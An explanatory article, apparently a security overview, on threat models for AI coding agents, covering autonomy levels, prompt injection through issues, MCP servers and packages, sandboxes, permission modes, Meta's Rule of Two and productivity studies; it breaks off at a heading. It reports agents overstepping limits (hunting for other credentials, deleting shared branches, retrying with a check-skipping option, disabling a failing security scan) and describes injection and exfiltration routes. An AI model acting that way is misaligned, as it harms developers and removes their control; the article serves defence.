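# Threat models for developers who use AI coding assistants: productivity and control of the development environment

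## What AI coding assistants can do on a developer's computer

An AI coding assistant is a program that uses a large language model to help people write software. Early ones suggested the next few words of code, which the developer could accept or ignore. Many current ones are coding agents, which can also edit files, run commands, install other people's software and submit their work for review. A coding agent usually works on the developer's own computer and through the developer's accounts, which together make up the development environment.

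Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. The figures come from two separate surveys, so the size of the rise is approximate.

Developers give agents this much access because it saves effort. An agent that can run a project's tests can check whether its change worked, so nobody has to paste error messages back and forth. The same access determines how much harm the agent can do if it makes a mistake or follows instructions that someone else planted. A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, from whom or what, how harm could enter, and which safeguards apply. It helps a developer weigh the saved effort against the possible harm, and it has to start from what the agent does.

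### From suggestions to actions

Before language models, tools such as Microsoft's IntelliSense completed single words and symbols based on the open file. Around 2018 TabNine, and later GitHub Copilot, began to suggest whole functions using models trained on public code. From late 2022 ChatGPT let people ask for code in plain language, and the editor Cursor then gave the model access to the whole project so it could propose changes across many files. Systems such as Devin, OpenHands and Claude Code added the ability to run commands.

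*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and divides it into six levels of autonomy, each defined by what the agent may do without permission and what the human still approves. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it in plain language.

| Level | What the agent does | What the human approves | How far a mistake can reach |
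|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | The line being written |
| L1, guided generation | Writes a piece of code on request | Whether to copy it into the project | That piece of code |
| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes | The project, once the developer accepts |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages, uses outside tools | Individual commands or risky steps | The developer's machine, build servers, connected services |
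| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished result | Shared infrastructure and live systems |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts tasks on its own | The policies that govern it, and exceptions | Whatever those policies allow |

The steps to L3 and L4 matter most for security. Up to L2, a bad suggestion does nothing until the developer accepts it. At L3, the agent acts, so a flaw can damage the machine before any new code is added to the project. At L4, the developer stops approving each step and reviews only the outcome, often a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review). A pull request shows only changed files, so it may contain no trace of a command that copied a password to another computer.

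GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, described in *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, is an example of L4. A developer assigns it an issue (a written bug report or request), and it works in the background on its own temporary machine, then can open a pull request. It can change only one repository (a project's store of code and history) per run, and a session lasts at most 59 minutes. Teams can also set it to start on a schedule or whenever somebody opens an issue, which comes close to L5.

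The levels describe ways of working rather than products. Jha and colleagues note that the same agent may operate at L2 when each change needs approval and at L4 when it works unattended in the cloud. A developer can also leave an agent unattended on a laptop, where it works without approval, as at L4, and can reach personal files and keys, as at L3.

### One request, step by step

A developer might type "fix this failing test", where a test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as it should. For a nearly identical request, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists six likely steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on what the previous one returned, rather than following a script written in advance.

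The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's agent Codex. The harness first gathers the material for a prompt: general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, guidance from several places (including project files), the current folder, and finally the developer's message. Software on OpenAI's servers arranges this material into one prompt and converts it into tokens, which are integers that represent fragments of text. The model then generates new tokens in reply.

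That reply is either a message to the developer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a certain command in a certain folder. The model chooses a call based on the tool descriptions in its prompt and whatever it has read so far. Here the first call would probably be to run the tests. If the permission settings allow it, the harness starts the command as an ordinary process on the machine, much as if the developer had typed it. The process runs the tests and any code they load, regardless of who wrote it.

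The harness then appends the output, including any error messages, to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model may next call a tool to read a source file, and the harness adds the file's contents to the prompt too. One request can involve hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model produces a message instead of another tool call.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. In Claude Code, the window holds the conversation, file contents, command output, the project's standing instructions and notes saved from earlier sessions. When it fills up, the harness replaces older material with a summary, and details can disappear, which affects safety as well as quality. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that a limit stated in conversation, such as "don't push", can be lost this way, and recommends a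 fixed rule for any limit that must hold.

### How a stranger's text gets in

By the time the agent edits the code, its context may hold one sentence from the developer and thousands of lines written by other people. The model receives all of it as a single stream of tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that this stream has no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content.

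According to Bolin, Codex labels each message in its prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant) that indicates how much weight the content should have. But the model must interpret these labels, and nothing enforces them. Codex also labels the guidance it has collected as "user", the same role it gives the developer's own request.

Prompt injection takes advantage of this by placing text in material the assistant reads that makes it follow someone other than its user. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) describes one route. A stranger opens an issue on a project and hides instructions in it. When a developer later asks the agent to fix that issue, the agent reads the hidden instructions along with the bug report and carries them out. Review comments, error messages, documentation and web pages can also carry such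 instructions. The stranger never needs to log in to the developer's machine. A successful injection can make an agent take actions on that machine, as Liu and colleagues point out, whereas a chatbot only produces bad text that the user can still reject.

Jha and colleagues explain that having the agent ignore every instruction it finds in a file fails as a defense in software work because projects are full of legitimate instructions. Documentation routinely lists the commands for installing a program, and a developer who asks the agent to set up the project wants it to follow them. The wording of a line alone may not show whether it is a legitimate instruction or an attack.

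An external artifact is anything made by others that the assistant reads or runs. Repositories and web pages count, and so do several kinds of component that developers add on purpose:

- An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or an editor rule file, is a text file in a project that the agent reads as guidance. It steers every session in that project, so one altered line can affect all later work.
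- A skill is a shareable bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. Claude Code normally keeps only a short description of each skill in its context and loads the rest when it uses the skill.
- An MCP server is a program that connects an agent to an outside tool or data source through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard released in November 2024. The server supplies descriptions of its own tools, which can themselves carry an injection, and it can change its list of tools in the middle of a session.
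- An extension, or plugin, adds functions to a code editor or an agent. It is software in its own right and can bring its own code onto the machine.
- A package is reusable code that a project downloads, usually from a public registry. Some packages run a script during installation, before the project has used any of their code.

### What a developer's account reaches

In a terminal, Anthropic writes, Claude Code can use "any command you could run". An operating system generally grants a program the rights of the person who started it. Unless something narrows the agent's access, then, it can reach roughly what the developer can:

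- source code, including an employer's private repositories, with the right to change it;
- SSH keys, which open other machines and code-hosting accounts, and the passwords and access tokens that sit in configuration files;
- cloud accounts, through command-line tools that are already signed in, and with them databases, storage and sometimes live services;
- publishing rights, such as pushing code to a shared repository or releasing a package that other people install;
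- build systems, which test and deploy code automatically and often hold secrets belonging to the whole organisation.

Few developers hold all of these, but many hold several. OWASP treats a hijacked agent with full permissions as equivalent to a compromised workstation. Opening the agent in one project folder does not necessarily confine it to that folder. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the Cursor agent may by default read files outside the project without asking. On October 1, 2026, Cursor added an option to require approval for such reads.

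Agents sometimes use this access with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from its internal incident log, of an agent that hit a login error partway through a task. The agent began searching configuration files and environment variables for other credentials instead of asking the user.

Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can easily reverse damage from its edits. It has no equivalent way to reverse changes to a remote database or a deployed service.

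### Four ways of running an agent

Developers control all this mainly through settings that determine who, if anyone, checks an action and what the action can access or change. The products use different names for much the same settings.

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Manual mode | Allowlist with an empty list | "Untrusted" approval policy |
| Bypass mode | bypassPermissions | Run Everything | Full access |
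| Automated review | Auto mode | Auto-review | Auto-review |
| Sandbox | Bash sandbox | Sandbox for shell commands | Sandbox, on by default |

A permission prompt is a request for the developer to approve one action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. Developers can exempt commands they consider harmless, such as the test command, and each exemption moves the session slightly from L3 towards L4.

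In bypass mode, the agent acts without asking for permission or going through any other check. Claude Code makes a few exceptions, and by default still stops for commands it recognises as deleting the home directory or the whole file system. Anthropic advises developers to use bypass mode only in isolated environments and states that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection. Even so, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

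In automated review, a separate model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the developer. Cursor made this the recommended default in May 2026, and Claude Code also made it the default for terminal sessions in 2026, unless the developer or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Claude Code allows most edits inside the project folder without review but sends most shell commands and network requests to the reviewing model. If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the developer for approval.

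Anthropic and Cursor disagree about what the reviewer should see. Anthropic does not show it the contents of files or web pages, so an injection in them cannot influence the reviewer directly. Cursor's reviewer can open files on the developer's machine, such as a script that the agent is trying to run. This lets it judge the script by its contents, but also exposes it to text that a stranger may have written.

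A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply even if the model has been misled. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says they also cover every program that the agent's commands start, including test runners and package managers. By default, Codex can read files, edit within the project and run routine commands there without asking for approval when it works locally. It must ask before doing anything beyond that, and the developer can have an automated reviewer handle those requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this changes who reviews the requests but not the sandbox's limits.

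A sandbox can run alongside either prompts or automated review, because these control whether an action goes ahead, while the sandbox limits what the action can reach. Sandboxes often cover only some actions. The Codex sandbox covers the shell commands that Codex itself runs but not tools from MCP servers, whose makers have to supply any limits themselves, as Bolin notes. In Cursor, a command that fails because of the sandbox can run again outside it if the automated reviewer approves. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, and each works on a separate machine, away from the developer's own files.

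## Building a threat model for a coding assistant

Whether a developer can reasonably leave an agent unattended depends on what the agent reads, what it can do and how much it decides by itself. Jha and colleagues build their threat model on these three dimensions, which they call information, operational authority and autonomy.

Information is everything that influences the agent's choices: the developer's request, project files, documentation, error messages, package descriptions, and notes saved from earlier sessions. It matters where each piece came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. An attack on information doesn't have to contain an instruction. For example, Jha and colleagues describe poisoned documentation that leads an agent to repeat the same flawed login check throughout a codebase.

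Operational authority is the set of actions the agent has permission to take. Credentials are a crude way of setting it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized there. A token that lets an agent push one fix may also let it delete other people's branches (parallel lines of work in a repository).

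Autonomy is the share of decisions that the developer has handed over, from L0 to L5. It can vary separately from the other two. An agent that studies a stranger's repository on an empty virtual machine reads risky information but has little authority, so the developer loses little by letting it work unsupervised. If an agent reads only a company's own code but has credentials for the company's live database, its information is safer and its authority is far greater.

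Jha and colleagues also rated the worst consequence of 21 threats at each level of autonomy. Prompt injection can harm the developer's machine from L3, whereas the harm from insecure generated code stays within the repository until L4. At L4 and L5, every threat on the list can reach live systems. The ratings are the researchers' judgment of the literature rather than measurements, but they suggest checking for prompt injection before a command runs and for insecure code before a change goes live.

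### Who might attack

The same survey sorts adversaries into five classes by what they can do.

| Adversary | What they control | Example in a coding project |
|---|---|---|
| External adversary | Text or files that the agent reads, with no access to the project itself | A stranger hides instructions in a bug report |
| Compromised insider | A legitimate account, misused by its owner or by a thief | Someone approves a harmful change from a colleague's stolen account |
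| Compromised agent | Whatever permissions the developer gave the agent | A hijacked agent runs commands with the developer's credentials |
| Third-party adversary | An outside tool or service that the agent uses | The operator of an MCP server returns false results |
| Supply-chain adversary | The model, its training data, a plugin or a package | An attacker takes over a popular package and adds malicious code to the next version |

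The external adversary needs the least access and knowledge. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) models an attacker who controls only a fragment of the outside text that reaches the assistant. This attacker cannot change the model, its training data or anything the developer wrote, and does not need to know the model's internals. On a public project, anyone who can post a comment has this level of access.

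Jha and colleagues use "compromised agent" both for agents that an outsider has manipulated and for agents whose own decisions are unreliable. The class is odd because an agent is not a person with a motive, but it is useful because limiting what the agent can do works in either case.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) treats the agent, any instructions injected into it and all the code it writes as untrusted from the start. It trusts only the host computer, its operating system, and the isolation and other safeguards around the agent. The developer then doesn't need to work out why an agent misbehaved. The approach assumes that the isolation holds, and it doesn't protect against a dishonest model provider.

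Vyskočil and colleagues also list what needs protecting beyond the developer's own machine, including the shared repository, outside services, the people who will use the finished software, and the account with the model provider. An agent needs an access key to reach its model, and an attacker who hijacks the agent may steal that key.

### Five trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where one part of a system relies on data or actions from another that it does not control. Jha and colleagues identify five in this kind of work:

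- Between the developer and the agent, requests and approvals cross. A developer in a hurry may ask an agent to make a failing build pass, and the agent may do so by switching off the security scan that was failing.
- Between the agent and the model, the prompt goes out and generated text comes back. A comment planted in a source file crosses here together with the developer's request and, according to *Hidden in the Comments*, carries the same authority.
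- Between the agent and its tools, commands go out and results come back. A malicious MCP server can report that an operation succeeded while concealing that it destroyed data. The developer, who often sees only the agent's summary, may not find out until the work is finished.
- Between the local machine and the cloud, code, data and credentials travel. One of the cases in Anthropic's incident log involved an agent that tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to GitHub's snippet-sharing service, although the user might have considered the script confidential.
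- Between the agent and the wider software ecosystem, packages and plugins come in. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and they tend to repeat the same invented names. An attacker can register such a name and wait for an agent at L3 or above to install the package unasked.

Harm often involves crossing several boundaries in one task. Jha and colleagues describe an attack that began with a malicious issue on a public project. An agent that used an MCP server to work with GitHub read the issue, opened one of the user's private repositories and copied what it found there into a pull request that anyone could see. The agent had permission for each step, so a safeguard that inspects one step at a time can approve all of them. The danger was in moving data from a private source to a public destination. Jha and colleagues consider tracking such data flows across repositories,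 MCP servers and build systems an unsolved problem.

### Harm without an attacker

Agents also cause damage without an attacker or a hostile model. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and two are of this kind: it goes beyond its task in trying to finish it, or it misjudges what an action will affect. The other two are that an injection hijacks it or that the model pursues a goal of its own.

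In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster for the closest matching name and tried to delete that job, which could have belonged to someone else. In a third case, a safety check failed while an agent was deploying software, and the agent retried with an option that skips the check.

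*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) defines this kind of overreach as a failure of authorization rather than capability. The agent can complete the stated task and still do damage along the way. The paper tests agents with ordinary requests that they can fulfill without going beyond what was asked. In one test, when asked to tidy up a project, three of four agents deleted an old configuration file of a type that commonly holds passwords and keys.

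*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, summarizes results from 500 such scenarios and roughly 7,500 runs. Agents that proceed freely, including Claude Code and Codex, overreached substantially more often than one that asks before continuing. Removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised Claude Code's overreach rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. The reviewers suspect that the agent was matching a sentence about scope rather than working out the limits from the task. Stating the limits takes one sentence, so it seems worth doing. The 0.0% rate is hard to interpret, however, because a prompt that states the limits also reveals much of what the test measures.

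*SNARE* (2026), which covered 10,000 runs, found that 19.51% of harmless tasks led to unauthorized extra actions. It used scenarios designed to provoke overreach, so the figure shows that the behavior is easy to elicit but doesn't measure how often a developer should expect it in ordinary work.

### Productivity and the loss of control

Liu and colleagues find it understandable that developers import rule files and turn on automatic approval, because both make work faster. They do not tell developers to stop using coding assistants, but they object to gaining that speed by silently giving untrusted inputs control of the development environment.

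A developer who looks at an unfamiliar package and then installs it has accepted a risk, but one whose agent follows a line in an imported rule file has given up the same control without knowing there was a decision to make. On this view, a threat model makes such hidden choices visible, and some of the risks may then be worth taking.

Vyskočil and colleagues agree that the conflict is real and argue more strongly for freedom. Everything an unsupervised agent can do on its own, from correcting its errors to installing packages, can also harm the developer, so the researchers label each such ability a "benefit/risk". They think that having to approve every step would erase the advantage of having an agent, and that most developers would eventually choose "allow all" anyway.

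Liu and colleagues want vendors to build assistants that handle outside text more safely and use safer defaults when the source of an instruction is uncertain. Vyskočil and colleagues doubt that instructing or monitoring a model can ever be enough, since anyone who can trick one agent might also trick a second agent that watches it. They would let the agent act freely inside a container that holds nothing valuable. The two groups disagree about whether models will learn to distinguish a developer's instructions from a stranger's reliably enough to guard valuable credentials.

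### The lethal trifecta

Two rules of thumb offer a way to act before anyone settles that question. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have influenced;
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

The attack begins with a prompt injection, a term coined by the programmer Willison. The agent reads the injected instruction in untrusted content, collects private data, and sends it out through an outside connection. A single web request is enough to send it. Removing any one of these three abilities stops the theft, even if the model has obeyed the attacker. Willison doubts products that promise to detect most attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through.

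The rule is hard to follow in ordinary coding because even a small job can involve all three abilities. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads error messages and documentation from packages that strangers wrote. The project folder contains a configuration file with a database password, and the agent needs the internet to download a newer version of a package.

Removing an agent's access to untrusted text, private data or outside connections has drawbacks. An agent restricted to the team's own writing cannot read the documentation of the packages it uses. Keeping private data from an agent requires a machine without keys or passwords, and a company's source code may itself be private. Willison (2026) considers the outside connection the easiest to cut, but an offline agent cannot install packages or look anything up. Allowing connections only to approved addresses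 restores some of these abilities, but it is safe only if none of those addresses lets a stranger collect what the agent sends. In open-source work the code is already public, so a contributor can remove the private data by keeping credentials off the machine, without losing much.

Following the rule, even perfectly, protects a developer only against theft. An injected instruction could still make the agent delete files or add a backdoor to the program. Willison acknowledged this gap later in 2025. In 2026, he described accidents, such as an agent wiping a live database, as a separate problem from prompt injection.

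### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering anything, such as a file, a database or a setting, so destructive attacks now count as well as theft. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

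One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that works across a company's internal infrastructure, with access to some production systems (B) and the ability to change them (C). To avoid A, the company filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review cases where the filter blocks something harmless. A large company that writes most of its own software might manage this, but for a small team whose project depends on hundreds of outside packages, the filter would remove much of what the agent needs.

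Splitting the work is often more practical. An agent with A and C can research a problem online and try out packages on a machine that holds no secrets. An agent with A and B can read a public bug report alongside the private code and draft a fix for a person to check and send. Meta also allows one session to move between combinations. An agent might start with internet access and no private data, then lose its connection permanently before it gains access to internal systems.

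Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected to calling the pair A and C safe, since an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

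The reply successfully defends the rule but makes it depend heavily on B. Meta's diagram counts source code as sensitive, and a coding agent is meant to change source code. On a strict reading, almost any agent working directly on a real project therefore already has B and C, so it must either avoid all outside text or work under supervision. The rule gives little support to the common habit of running an agent unattended in the main copy of a project, with the developer's usual accounts signed in.

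Meta states that the rule does not cover accidents or excessive privileges. The agent that tried to delete shared branches had read nothing hostile, so avoiding A would not have prevented the attempt. Meta also warns that a person may approve a request without reading it, which provides no real supervision.

### A worked example

Neither rule helps developers decide how much risk to accept for an hour of saved time. A simple expected-value formula can at least show which quantities matter. The formula and all the numbers here are illustrative, not estimates from any study.

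Net monthly value = n·t·w − n·p·s·m·L

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| n | Tasks per month | 200 |
| t | Hours saved per task by not supervising the agent | 0.25 |
| w | Value of one hour | $80 |
| p | Chance that the material read for a task is malicious | 1 in 10,000 |
| s | Chance that the agent obeys it | 0.6 |
| m | Miss rate of the safeguards | 1 (they catch nothing) |
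| L | Loss if the attack succeeds | $500,000 |

(L alone stands for the loss here and has no connection with the autonomy levels L0 to L5.)

Saving 0.25 hours on each of 200 tasks gives the developer 50 hours a month, worth $4,000 at $80 an hour. A loss occurs only if the material is malicious, the agent obeys it and the safeguards miss the action. The chance of all three is 0.00006 per task, which gives about 0.012 successful attacks a month. At $500,000 per attack, the expected loss is $6,000 a month, $2,000 more than the gain.

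If the developer switches to a model that follows malicious instructions only 5% of the time, the expected loss falls to $500. If the developer instead keeps the original model but removes the valuable credentials, so that a successful attack costs $20,000, the expected loss falls to $240.

| Arrangement | Expected monthly loss | Net monthly value | Break-even value of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $6,000 | −$2,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
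| s falls to 0.05 | $500 | $3,500 | 1 in 1,250 |
| L falls to $20,000 | $240 | $3,760 | 1 in 600 |
| Both changes | $20 | $3,980 | 1 in 50 |

The last column gives the value of p at which the value of the saved time equals the expected loss. This value doesn't depend on the number of tasks, n, because n multiplies both the gain and the loss. If an arrangement loses money on average, the expected loss grows as the developer uses the agent more.

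Developers can control L more directly than s, an advantage that the dollar figures do not show. They decide which credentials to leave within reach, while s depends on the model and on how inventive attackers are. Willison recommends giving agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. Vyskočil and colleagues keep the real keys outside the agent's container and insert them into outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without seeing its key. This prevents theft of the key, but a hijacked agent might still misuse the service while the connection is open. The reduction in L therefore depends on what the account allows as well as on who can read the key.

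The formula also overstates the value of supervision, because it counts the whole expected loss as a result of stopping supervision. If a supervising developer would miss half of the harmful actions, an expected loss of $3,000 would remain even with supervision. Stopping would then add only $3,000 of expected loss while saving $4,000 of time, so the starting arrangement would be worthwhile by $1,000. In an experiment that Willison discusses, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, which would make the case for supervision weaker still. Poor supervision is a reason to reduce s or L whichever mode the developer uses, not to accept the remaining risk.

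### What the formula leaves out

The weakest input is p. Researchers can count malicious packages in a registry, but that count does not give p, because developers do not pick packages at random and an agent also reads issues, web pages and error messages. Without a measured value, the break-even column is more useful than the net value because it shows how rare attacks would have to be for developers to break even.

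Both p and s can also change. Attackers choose their targets, so p may rise with L because a machine with valuable credentials may attract more attacks. They also adapt to defenses. Willison reports that one research team, allowed to keep refining its attacks, got past 12 published defenses, most of them in more than 90% of attempts. A low s measured against a fixed list of attacks may therefore rise once someone works on attacking that particular agent.

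The losses are also rare and large, which an average doesn't show. In the starting example, the chance of a successful attack is about 1.2% in any month and 13% over a year. Most developers would save time for a year and see no harm, which could persuade them that the arrangement is safe, but a few would lose $500,000. A large company might absorb that loss and a freelancer might not, so the same expected loss can justify different decisions. Even a large company cannot assume its losses are independent, because one compromised package can reach many developers on the same day.

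For this reason, some risk frameworks do not average their scores. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how widely harm could spread, whether anyone can reverse it and how data could leave. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores on the other dimensions can't hide a potential disaster. The rule also makes the tier imprecise, because long-term memory alone scores a 3. An agent that keeps notes between sessions therefore counts as high-risk even if it can access almost nothing.

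Accidents require a separate term because they do not depend on p or s. The developer would subtract n·a·k·D, where a is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action unprompted, k is the safeguards' miss rate for such actions and D is the damage. If an agent attempted a $5,000 mistake once in 2,000 tasks and nothing stopped it, the 200 tasks would add $500 of expected loss. The miss rate has its own symbol because a safeguard may catch accidents and attacks at different rates. Anthropic's automated reviewer, for example, missed 17% of real overeager actions but 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out. Backups and limited permissions reduce D, but cutting off untrusted text does not.

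The formula also adds up gains and losses as though they belonged to one person, but the developer may keep the saved time while the employer pays for the breach and customers lose their data. Gumbley and Ryan warn in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that harm can spread from a developer's machine to production systems, because developers usually work with elevated privileges.

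Suppose that the developer in the example keeps all the time saved but would personally bear only $10,000 of the $500,000 loss. The developer's own expected loss is $120 a month, against a gain of $4,000, so running the agent without supervision looks worthwhile to the developer. When everyone's gains and losses are counted, it still loses an average of $2,000 a month. An employer who lets each developer choose the mode should therefore expect more risk-taking than the company would choose for itself. The employer can narrow this gap by giving agents separate accounts with few rights, which reduces the loss without requiring anyone to work more slowly. Customers cannot make these choices, so their protection depends on developers and employers taking customers' losses into account.

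## Measured effects on developers' output

The expected-loss formula includes t, the time a developer saves by not supervising an agent. Researchers have rarely measured it. Most of them instead measure the effect of using an AI tool at all, by comparing developers who use one with developers who don't.

Suppose a task takes four hours by hand, three hours with an agent whose commands the developer approves one by one, and two hours and 45 minutes with the same agent running unattended. Using the agent saves one hour, which the developer loses only by giving up the agent. Letting it run unattended saves another 15 minutes, and the developer loses only those 15 minutes by going back to permission prompts. A developer deciding how freely an agent should act therefore has to weigh the added risk against the 15 minutes rather than the total saving of an hour and a quarter.

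### Early experiments

Randomized experiments with early tools gave conflicting results about how much the tools helped developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers a tool that suggested code as they typed. Developers with access completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

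A count of completed tasks can rise without any extra work, because a developer can split one task into two. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by defining each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI for it. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organization METR, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

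The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

In the trial, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

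The 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. Becker and colleagues warned that many of the likely causes were specific to their setting and that later models might speed up the same developers. The slowdown is even weaker evidence about autonomous use, since the developers used an early agent interactively, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out. The gap between how fast developers believed they worked and their measured speed is the more durable finding. A developer who estimates t from a feeling of having worked faster could get even its sign wrong.

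### A follow-up that many developers avoided

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. With AI allowed, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR reports these results as a "speedup" of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time, as in the original trial. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

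METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred some developers. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

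Leaving a few tasks out of a study can hide a large effect. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the long task from the study, the measured saving is zero.

The remaining tasks had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent in the background while working on something else and couldn't say how much time each task had taken. Such multitasking is one of the main ways autonomy might save time, so a trial that times single tasks is badly suited to measuring that saving.

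METR nevertheless thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. Its conversations with participants suggested this, and the developers and tasks missing from the study were those with the highest expected gains, so the estimates are probably a lower bound. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. That caution seems right, because developers who refuse to work without AI expect a lot from it, but so did the developers in the first trial, and such expectations are not reliable evidence of actual gains.

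Time saved also differs from value gained. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. The answers can differ when AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would not have been worth building by hand. Counting the hours saved would then make the gain in value look far larger than it was.

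### More pull requests at Microsoft

Researchers can use company records to study developers without asking them to give up their tools. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed Microsoft engineers who used either of two terminal-based agents, Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, in the week of January 5, 2026.

To estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, the researchers built a statistical forecast, called a synthetic control, from the output of engineers who never used either tool. They fitted it to 461 days of earlier data, using how the two groups' output had moved together. Between January 5 and April 29, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than the forecast, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference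 small enough to be chance, so there was no clear sign that the gain was fading.

This design removes the effects of anything that affects both groups, such as holidays, but not of anything that affects adopters alone, such as a product launch. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived on October 6, 2025. The estimated effect was −1.1% (interval −10.6% to +8.6%), so the method didn't produce a gain where none should exist. This is reassuring, but some engineers may have started using an agent in January because they had a busy few months ahead.

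A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another, so differences in skill between engineers can't explain its results. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five days or more. But differences between weeks can explain this pattern, since an engineer who spends a week in meetings writes little code and has little use for a coding agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association rather than an effect.

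Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot's code completion, chat and an agent inside their editors, so the 24% isn't the gain over working without AI. The researchers recorded whether engineers used the agents, not whether they approved each command, so the figure doesn't measure the gain from autonomy either. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot CLI, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their choices. They also note that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

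### The review bottleneck

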